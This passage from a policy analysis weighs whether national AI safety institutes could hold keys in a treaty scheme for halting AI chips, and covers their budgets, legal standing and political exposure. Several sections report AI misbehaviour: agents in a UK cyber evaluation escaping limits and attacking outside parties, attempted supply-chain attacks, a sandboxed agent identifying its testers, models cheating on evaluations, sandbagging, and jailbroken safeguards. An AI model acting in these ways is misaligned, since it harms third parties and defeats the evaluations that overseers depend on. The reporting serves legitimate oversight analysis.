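In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and shared out its work among other departments. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government for the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of July 22. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued that DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation and that another reorganisation would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus. In SC Magazine UK, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic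 took the move as a sign that the government considers AI a concern for every department. She also asked whether the institute could still work closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's cyber defence body, once responsibility for AI and cyber policy was split. The institute's testing continued at least at first, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the US institute came out the day after the fact sheet.

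*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star, put the institute's government funding at £360 million and its staff at roughly 100. The Associated Press's comparison of the British and US institutes' budgets implies that the British one gets about $80 million, or £60 million, a year. At that rate £360 million would last about six years. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, including some who held senior roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Unlike the US institute, it could probably pay for a signer's work without cutting its testing.

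Keeping staff is harder. Below the senior leaders, salaries reach £145,000, and many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them call a "tour of duty", which implies they will eventually leave. In May the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By September Henry de Zoete was director, and by October the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left. A decision to refuse a signature would depend on a few experienced people, who might have just left.

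The government promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. Their existing chips have no authorization lock, so they would keep running during a halt. The institute could therefore continue testing open-weight models, which the US institute might be unable to do on rented cloud servers. Developers of closed models keep the weights and run the models on their own chips, which a halt would stop. The institute would then have to advise on restarting those chips using only measurements it had made before the halt.

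The institute cannot compel anyone to give it a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories and that only legislation could change this. According to The Star, the institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. They usually see a model shortly before release. A system could escape its developer's control months earlier, during training or internal use, and the institute might learn of it only if the company chose to report it.

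In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people. The UK institute has more than a hundred experts but no law to enforce. Proposals to give it a basis in law have not changed that, and it currently has no more authority to withhold a signature than the US institute has.

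### The change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on February 14, 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and with the national security agencies.

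Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and some critics saw the new name as another gesture toward the Trump administration. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected to the removal of bias from the remit. The objection has merit, because AI systems that treat people unfairly already cause harm, and few other public bodies have the technical staff to study them. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, replied that it had focused on security from the start.

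The institute's publications mostly support Hogarth. The AI Security Institute's blog goes back to February 2024, and none of its posts from the year before the renaming was about bias, so ministers gave up a subject on which the institute had done little public work. Its research on how AI influences people continued under the new name. In September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and that December the journal *Science* published its large experiments on AI persuasion. The additions came mainly from the new partnerships, which covered crimes AI might enable, AI-generated images of child abuse, and fraud.

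The institute kept working on loss of control after its renaming in February 2025. In March it set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control. It then released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself without human help, and ControlArena, a software library for experiments on keeping AI agents under control even if they work against their operators. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That programme had raised £27 million by then. The US institute, by contrast, left loss of control off its list of priorities when it dropped "safety" from its name.

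The security ties matter more for Buterin's condition that one signer have no military affiliation. The institute's parent department is civilian, and so is GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. However, the institute works with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and its findings feed into daily dealings with national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A friendly government might still accept the institute as the non-military signer, but one with reason to fear British intelligence probably would not.

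### What the research would tell a signer

In July 2026 the institute published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, the testers used specific cyber tasks and attacks on simulated networks. They measured the gap as the time between the release of each open model and the earlier release of closed models that performed about as well.

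The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The US institute's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 agree with the lower end of the new range. Open models also cost much less to run, and users can easily get around their safeguards because no company controls access. The UK institute warned that defenders will have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

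A signer could use this result to estimate how long a danger would stay contained. Suppose the institute found that a new closed model could disable power grids, and that its developer kept it under strict control. If the gap between closed and open models held, people could download a model with similar skills four to seven months later, after about 17 to 30 weekly authorizations. Halting authorizations during that time could stop rivals from training the open model if their chips had the lock. A halt after its release would be much less effective because owners of older chips could keep running it.

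A signer could not use the study to decide whether to begin a halt, because it measures the gap between two groups of models. That gap could be four months whether both groups were harmless or both were catastrophic. Like the US institute's scores, the study also provides little evidence about whether a model would attack without being asked to.

The AI Security Institute also tracks how capable AI models are. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of models released between 2022 and October 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold over a two-year treaty negotiation. By May 2026 the institute was measuring a faster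 rate, with the length doubling every few months. Any fixed threshold for a halt would therefore need frequent revision, and the signers would have to agree in advance on who could revise it.

When it had early access to a model, the institute worked quickly enough for a weekly schedule. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced it. The same month, the institute found that an AI agent in an isolated computing environment (a sandbox) had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

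Its researchers have also documented several reasons to distrust a reassuring score, so a British signer would at least know how weak the evidence of safety was. In July 2026 they reported that models had cheated in all of their cyber capability evaluations. They found that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes both its measured ability and how fast the field seems to advance, so a test with a low limit can understate a danger. They have tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

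The institute would also have trouble using safeguard failures as grounds for refusing to sign, because it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT. The institute reports that a 2025 exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. If one broken safeguard were enough to justify a halt, the institute would have to refuse to sign every week. It would need a more demanding standard for halting, but its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and others decide how to respond.

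### The institute's own incident

The institute's most direct evidence about loss of control came from an accident during a routine cyber evaluation, when AI agents took sustained action that nobody had approved against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on August 5 that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In late September, the institute published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the real target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In October, it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the accident.

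The institute deserves credit for disclosing its own failure. The incident also shows how hard the weekly decision would be. During an exercise run by one of the world's best-funded groups of government testers, AI agents escaped its limits and acted against people outside it. Yet almost everyone would have thought it excessive to stop most of the world's AI chips in response. Signers would need to write rules in advance that distinguish this kind of event from the start of something worse.

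The accident also affects how the institute should store a key. On October 1 the institute described changes to the security of its evaluations and said what work remained. An agent that reached the key through a shared network could destroy it and cause an accidental halt, or steal it and supply a signature that the British signer had refused. The institute could largely avoid both dangers by keeping the key in a separate building under separate staff.

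### The withholding of American models

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos allows more of them and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated the model's overall cyber abilities as the strongest of any the company had released. It also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

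A signer would have wanted an independent evaluation of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic did not submit the model to the UK institute. Jones (2026), relaying a Financial Times report in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers before a release. Only American organisations received the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to collaborate with companies, including Anthropic. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

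The decision followed a summer of American controls on access to AI models, beginning with the June export controls on Anthropic. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. OpenAI classed Astra's cyber ability as "critical".

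On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly one of the officials behind the June instruction to the US institute to pause its reports.

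A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This explanation fits Anthropic's behaviour but not the British tests of Astra three weeks earlier, so the policy either had exceptions or was newer than the official suggested. It was also only a request, though Anthropic appears to have complied and had good reason to, having just been through export controls.

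The US government's concern was reasonable in itself. A model with relaxed safeguards can help its users attack computer systems, and it is more likely to leak as more organisations gain access. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, said the request came amid official worry about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models. Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, later told The Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. The institute's accident in August gave officials another argument for caution, although American models had caused the accident.

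The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's account that Narayan's private lobbying restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softer American attitude toward international safety work. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

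Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the reports in Politico and The Telegraph. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was longer, at 40 days from its release to the reported reversal. Under a weekly scheme, five or six authorizations would have fallen due in that time, and for each one a British signer would have had no test results of its own on Anthropic's strongest model.

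The UK institute could have signed anyway, but its signature would have been a formality. It could have relied on American test results, but officials had restricted what the US institute published. One government would also, in effect, have controlled two signatures. Buying ordinary access to Fable 5.1 would have helped only a little, since its safeguards block many of the tasks that testers most want to measure.

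A treaty could instead tell signers to refuse to sign whenever a government denies them access to a model. Under that rule, the White House would have had to choose in September between sharing Mythos 5.1 and shutting down American data centres, and it would probably have shared the model. But the rule would also let a dispute between two allies stop every covered chip in the world. American officials would see that risk during negotiations and might well refuse to join the scheme.

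The institute at least knew what it was missing, because Anthropic had announced the model. A government that wanted to prevent a halt would have the strongest reason to hide the one system that might justify it, and a company could use such a system internally without announcing it. A British signer, unaware of the system, might then keep signing authorizations in good faith for months. The September episode was brief and public, and ministers could resolve it by lobbying, but a real emergency might be long and secret, and lobbying might not resolve it.

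### Independence and acceptance abroad

The lobbying also shows how much the institute depends on ministers. Narayan, who secured its access, attends cabinet. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising Keir Starmer, then prime minister. The Cabinet Office, which has housed the institute since July, is also leading the adoption of AI across the civil service. It is extending a programme that uses advanced AI to defend government systems, after pilots that helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. A halt would shut down any of those tools that ran on covered chips, so the Cabinet Office would have its own reason to want the institute to sign.

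The institute has some protections in practice. It publishes unwelcome findings, including some about companies whose goodwill it needs. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. This reflects well on the people involved, but a successor could behave differently, and no law would protect a director who refused to sign when a minister wanted them to. The institute does not pass the test of independence, although it is in a better position than the US institute.

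The UK institute's best claim to a signing key is probably its standing abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it could be an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. It coordinates the network and has signed cooperation agreements or joint statements with Australia, France and Germany. Other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for testing models. Burnham has promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common safety standards.

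The United States and China would be harder to persuade. The Trump administration prefers companies to regulate themselves. It was reluctant to let British testers see a new model before its own agencies did, so it would be very unlikely to let American data centres depend on a British signature. Chinese officials would notice that the institute describes its job as sharing findings with allies, and that it tested Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans. Both governments would also worry that Britain could force a halt with little loss to itself, since it has only a small share of the world's AI chips.

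## The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and other members

Even if the American and British institutes gained the powers they lack, a scheme with three signers would need a third body to hold a key. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with similar institutes, many of them set up with British help. A third signature is a useful safeguard only if its holder could disagree with the American and British institutes and defend its conclusion with evidence. If the third institute just followed the British findings, Britain would in effect have two votes.

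### Japan

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of the Japan AI Safety Institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. It has kept its original name. Its office is inside IPA, a public agency for information technology under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. In a July presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations that take part in its work. A council led by the Cabinet Office considers government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director oversees its projects. The defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat take part in the council, so the institute would be a poor choice for Buterin's signer without military ties.

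Japan's institute has no power over companies. A 2024 government strategy named it the country's central body for AI safety, but the strategy is not a law. Japan's AI Act, fully in force since September 2025, provides for investigations of cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and for guidance and advice to businesses. The institute's role is to give investigators technical support.

*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, an April 2026 paper by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) on how to strengthen the country's AI safety institute, put the institute's staff at 31, including people who also work for IPA or RIKEN, a national research organisation. The institute received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, about $2.5 million at the paper's exchange rate. The next supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, or about $59 million, to strengthen it. That is almost six times the US institute's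 annual budget, but supplementary budgets are one-off. The governing Liberal Democratic Party has asked for a stable annual grant instead.

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff at Japan's AI safety institute, as in Britain. But the Cabinet Office plans for only 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. To speed up recruitment, ministries were to lend the institute 13 officials for one or two years each. These officials would then return to ministries that might have opposed a halt, which would give them a personal reason not to refuse a signature.

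#### Research or coordination

Japan's AI Safety Institute mainly coordinates and publishes the work of others. According to the Cabinet Office, it lacked the staff and money to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. Japan's national research institutes have expertise in AI safety, but the AI Safety Institute had not managed to direct their work and only used their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics created a dataset to make the output of Japanese-language models safer, and the AI Safety Institute gave it to other countries under its own name. The AI Safety Institute also released a tool, built by NEC and other contractors, that automatically checks AI systems for harmful output.

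The Cabinet Office also found that the institute had not tested AI for deliberate malfunction, attempts to manipulate people's beliefs, or hidden back doors. A signer would most need the test for deliberate malfunction, because an AI system that had escaped human control might deliberately behave well while its operators were watching.

In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute called itself a "virtual organization" whose member bodies handle information under different rules. It wrote that its many layers of governance made it hard to respond flexibly and promptly, and that limits on civil service pay made recruitment harder. These are serious handicaps for a body that would have to make decisions every week. The economy ministry (経済産業省) had made a similar assessment in January in its plan for strengthening the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*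 (2026). It added that Japan was not properly prepared for incidents with hard-to-find causes in the most advanced AI systems. Under the plan, money for new guides, tools and benchmarks passes through IPA to private contractors, so much of the resulting expertise may stay with them.

Most of the work of Japan's AI safety institute in 2025 and early 2026 helped companies use AI safely. It published guides to evaluation, data quality, incident response and the role of a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it released a free, open-source evaluation tool, and about ten companies then joined a task force to improve it. The institute also ran working groups on robotics and healthcare. Ordinary business use probably causes most of the harm from AI in Japan today, so this was a sensible use of 30 people, but it gave them little practice in judging emergencies.

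#### Plans for in-house testing

Japan's government wants its AI safety institute to test models itself. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, said in a March 2026 presentation that it was being strengthened so that it could evaluate AI as the UK institute does (*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について*, 村上, 2026). The Cabinet Office's plan includes tests of whether advanced models help people make chemical or biological weapons. By July the institute had reduced its six teams to three, including one for evaluation and research and one for security.

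Its remit has grown too. *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026), the director's May presentation, lists preventing threats to national security, including AI-related events that endanger lives, among the institute's three roles. The institute's overall purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. A director could argue that people will use AI only if they trust it and that a halt might preserve that trust, but companies that sued over a halt would quote the statement of purpose in court.

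Japan's strongest technical work may continue to come from the institute's partners. On October 14, 2026, the national communications research institute NICT announced a project with the AI developer Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet. Their platform will repeatedly check generative AI with borderline questions, and the partners hope to start running it in the next fiscal year (日本時事新聞, *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら*, 2026). A Japanese signer could use the results if NICT agreed to share them quickly.

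#### Evidence for a halt and outside pressure

In 2026 the Japanese institute could not have judged from its own evidence whether a halt was justified. It could download and test open-weight models, but these trail the strongest closed ones, so such tests alone might reveal a danger months too late. For closed models it would have depended on the developers and foreign testers. Its October 2025 agreement with Anthropic covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on trends. The Cabinet Office's list of the main terms does not include access to unreleased models, although the governing party wants foreign developers to ask the institute to test their models before release.

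The US institute would be an unreliable source, since it has largely stopped publishing. British findings would be more useful, but a Japanese signer that relied on them would also have had no evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September. Murakami's staff could still add something by questioning British results before accepting them, but to do this well they would need the raw data as well as the published summary.

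Japan would find it hard to defy Washington because American forces based in Japan are central to its defence and its AI users depend on American models. In November, Japan was planning to ask American AI companies for early warning of software flaws, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. The government knows this dependence is a problem. On July 14 the cabinet approved the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), and MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported that it aims to avoid dependence on particular vendors or countries. But the plan also calls for cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026). China also has leverage as a major trading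 partner and supplier of materials such as rare earths, though a Japanese government would probably resist Chinese pressure more readily than American pressure.

Japan has some diplomatic standing of its own. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles for advanced AI, and 56 countries and regions have joined the group that supports it. This support would help a Japanese government propose that a Japanese official be able to stop data centres in member countries, but it does not mean the members would agree.

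### South Korea

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The institute reports to the Ministry of Science and ICT and still has "safety" in its name. ETRI lent it eight staff at first, with plans for 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper reported criticism that this was too few people for the work. The institute's current staff numbers and budget are not known.

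#### The institute in the AI Basic Act

South Korea's institute has a basis in legislation, unlike the American, British and Japanese institutes. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and Article 12 of the official text, published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), covers the institute. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on January 22, 2026, and combine support for the AI industry with basic duties on safety and transparency, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

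According to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" an institute that researches and analyses the risks of AI and cooperates on safety. This makes it harder for a government to abolish the role quietly, but it protects the institute's staff less, because a minister who can designate the institute could presumably designate a different one. The Act also places AI policy under a presidential council, so the president's views would carry great weight in any decision on a halt.

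South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's AI safety institute a research role and no power to stop anything. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, recommended amending Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. If the institute needed new legislation for that, it would also need it to withhold a signature that most of the world's AI chips required. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters at the launch that it was not a regulatory agency and would not obstruct Korean AI companies' expansion abroad. He was reassuring an industry worried about the new law, but an institute that signed chip authorizations would sometimes have to obstruct every company at once.

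ITIF also objected to the Act's use of computing power to decide which AI systems are covered, arguing that compute does not reliably predict risk. If ITIF is right, that is a strong argument against using training compute to choose which individual models to restrict. It is a weaker argument against a halt, which stops all covered chips without trying to identify the dangerous model. But if compute is a poor predictor of risk, a dangerous system might need few chips, in which case older chips without the lock could be enough to run it.

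Much of the law deals with more ordinary risks. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes student assessment and public services among the high-impact uses of AI. The Stimson Center judged the government's preparations in 2025 insufficient. According to the patent attorney Chung (2026), in *APAA e-Newsletter (Issue No. 53, June 2026)*, the Act began with a one-year grace period. South Korea will therefore begin to learn only in 2027 how well its officials enforce these rules against companies that resist.

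#### Testing work and exposure

The South Korean institute appears to do more testing of its own than Japan's. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the two institutes' first joint technical workshop, which brought together about 30 of their researchers and engineers on October 8 and 9, 2026. The South Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluations and multimodal red teaming, which attacks a model with inputs such as images as well as text to find weaknesses. This experience is relevant because many advanced models accept images and sound.

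Red teaming mostly reveals whether users can get round a model's safeguards. The UK institute finds ways to do this in every leading model, so a South Korean report of another one would not settle whether to halt. To make its own case, the South Korean institute would need tests for loss of control and early access to American models. It is not known whether it has either. If it grew only to the planned 30 people, it would probably have to rely on British or American work for the hardest judgements.

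South Korea's government is exposed to pressure from both the United States and China. American troops help defend the country against North Korea. Its largest chip companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, have factories in China that need American equipment, so Washington could restrict their supplies and Beijing could restrict their operations. But the two companies also make most of the high-bandwidth memory in advanced AI chips, which chip designers could not easily replace. This gives Seoul some bargaining power over the design of an authorization scheme. Seoul would be less able to resist pressure over any single week's authorization, because a refusal to sign could bring retaliation within days.

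### Singapore

In 2024 Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to *About Trust Technologies* by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital industry. The centre researches technologies that help people to trust digital systems. It says a grant of S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation has funded its work since October 2022. The grant began before the institute existed and pays for the whole centre, so it does not show the institute's own budget. The institute's staff numbers are also unknown.

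The Singapore AISI initially chose four areas of work: testing and evaluation, safe model design and deployment, assurance about AI-generated content, and governance. It also gives scientific advice for the government's AI policy. The institute operates under an official designation, so it has no statutory power to demand a model or stop one.

#### What the university host does and does not protect

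Nanyang Technological University (NTU) gives Singapore's institute some distance from ministers. NTU employs the researchers, so a minister who disliked a finding could not simply transfer them. Academics also expect to publish, and colleagues abroad might notice if a team suddenly stopped. A university centre seems to meet Buterin's condition of no military ties better than an institute whose council includes the defence ministry, as Japan's does, or one that works with a military laboratory, as Britain's does. However, universities also take defence research contracts, so a treaty would have to provide for checks on NTU's.

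The arrangement protects the centre much less from government pressure through funding and policy. IMDA and the National Research Foundation pay for the centre, and IMDA (2026) presents it as part of a national system for AI safety alongside the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The government could move the designation to another body or decline to renew the grant, so a director could resist a minister for a few weeks and then lose the funding. IMDA is responsible for expanding the technology sector as well as regulating it, and a halt would damage that sector.

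Hosting an institute at a university may also add weaknesses that a government department does not have. NTU's leaders might give up the role to protect the university from lawsuits over a halt. A campus with visiting researchers is also a hard place to safely store a secret key or an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. American officials worried about leaks when they asked companies to withhold models from a British government body, and they would probably worry more about a foreign university. IMDA or a security agency could hold the key instead, but the official controlling it might then overrule the researchers, and the university's distance from government would no longer protect the decision.

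#### Testing, evidence and exposure

Singapore has put much of its effort into methods that others can use. On May 18, 2026, its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers, which the AI Verify Foundation calls the first of its kind in Asia. Singapore also runs a regular red-teaming challenge, to which the Japanese institute brought private security companies in January 2026. Accredited testers could give a Singaporean signer extra help in a crisis, but they would be private companies with clients who use AI, and the signer would have to manage that conflict of interest.

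Singapore's institute could probably examine an open-weight model competently, but it is not known whether it has access to the strongest closed models before release. Like Japan's institute, it would need findings from testers with better access to justify a halt. It might use those findings differently from Japan's, however, because Singapore's government has relations with both the United States and China to protect.

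In 2026 Singapore expanded its work with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. Under the same plans, IMDA and the national robotics programme are to develop robot applications with companies including China's Unitree and Slamtec, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners*. IMDA wrote in February that Singapore was not importing its approach to AI safety from the United States or Europe. China's government might therefore accept a Singaporean signer more easily than one from an American ally.

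The same relationships give both the United States and China ways to put pressure on Singapore. Singapore depends on trade and on imported AI chips, which Washington can restrict, and its defence relies on close cooperation with the United States. Chinese companies also matter to its economy. Under a 3-of-3 rule, each power could try to make Singapore refuse to sign, and either could punish it for refusing. A small state might prefer not to hold a key that exposed it to this pressure.

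### Canada and its partnership with Britain

Canada opened its institute in November 2024 inside the federal department for innovation and industry, with C$50 million over five years. It is still called the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and its role in government is advisory. Its research partners include CIFAR, a Canadian research funder. In July 2025 it and the UK institute announced the Alignment Project, an international research fund that Japan's Cabinet Office values at ¥3 billion, about £15 million at the rate in its paper. Canada's institute is therefore one of the few covered here with a direct record of supporting work on keeping AI under human control.

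On October 13, 2026, the UK and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety that they had first announced in May 2024. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the countries will develop compatible security standards and share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The two countries' institutes will hold regular technical exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods. The two sides will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

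Because the agreement says only "explore," it does not commit either institute to test a model for the other. It also gives them no shared power to act on a result. The agreement would help a Canadian signer understand British evidence, and staff who had worked in London could judge how much confidence to place in a score. But using the same methods and data would also make the two institutes more likely to misread a model in the same way.

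Using Five Eyes channels also makes Canada dependent on the United States, a member that contributes much of the group's intelligence. American officials might object if Canada used sensitive reports to justify stopping American data centres. Canada has little alternative, because its economy and defence are closely tied to the United States, which could retaliate over trade far more quickly than China could.

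Canada's government has at least shown interest in limits on AI. According to the UK Cabinet Office, Prime Minister Mark Carney has signed an international appeal for control of the most advanced models. The appeal dates from September 21, 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Three days earlier, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, had convened ministers from like-minded countries to discuss cooperation on safety. A director of the Canadian institute who wanted to refuse a signature might therefore find support in the cabinet. A later government could take a different view, and the institute has no law of its own to protect it.

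### Australia, France and India

Australia announced its institute, one of the youngest in the network, in November 2025, with about A$30 million in funding and a place in the industry department. The British institute has a cooperation arrangement with Australia, and Five Eyes membership would give an Australian signer another route to British and American findings. The signer would almost certainly need those findings until the institute has built its own testing record. Australia relies on the United States for defence, including the planned purchase of nuclear-powered submarines, while China is its largest trading partner. Beijing restricted imports of Australian wine, barley and other goods in 2020 after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, so an Australian government would know that refusing an authorization might bring trade retaliation.

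France created INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and AI security, in early 2025. INESIA coordinates existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. The prime minister's office for defence and national security runs it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business. It would therefore fail Buterin's condition of no military ties, although France could give a key to another body.

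Japan's Cabinet Office groups France with the European Union, which relies on the AI Act and market rules, and contrasts this approach with the American and British effort to build testing ability inside government. France has experienced cybersecurity and AI researchers who could assess foreign evidence critically. It is not known whether its institute, INESIA, has the access and staff to judge a halt from its own evidence. France is less exposed to American security pressure than Japan or South Korea because it has its own nuclear weapons, but its data centres still depend largely on American-designed chips. The government also wants the French developer Mistral to succeed, so it would have a commercial reason to influence a French signer.

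India announced its institute in January 2025. The electronics and IT ministry runs it through the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to build up the country's AI industry. Universities and other partners do much of the research under a "hub and spoke" model. India does not belong to the network, according to the member list in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but the network met alongside the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026.

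India's main attraction as a signer is its standing among developing countries. Because it has no military alliance with the United States, its participation might persuade those countries that the scheme was more than an arrangement among American allies. However, its disputed border and military rivalry with China would make Beijing suspicious, and Washington has leverage over India because India needs imported chips for its AI plans. India's institute is outside the network, so it would also need a separate arrangement to receive the findings that members share.

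### The seven institutes against the five tests

None of the seven institutes has the power to withhold chip authorizations, so they all fail the test of authority. They lack this power for different reasons, and some would need more legal change than others to gain it.

| Institute | Judgement | Authority | Independence | Reliability | Acceptance by other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Fails for now: in April 2026 it could not evaluate models itself | Fails: it gives advice and technical support | Fails: ministries, including defence, guide its work | Weak: about 30 staff, one-off funding and slow, layered decisions | Partial: the Hiroshima AI Process helps, but China would see an American ally |
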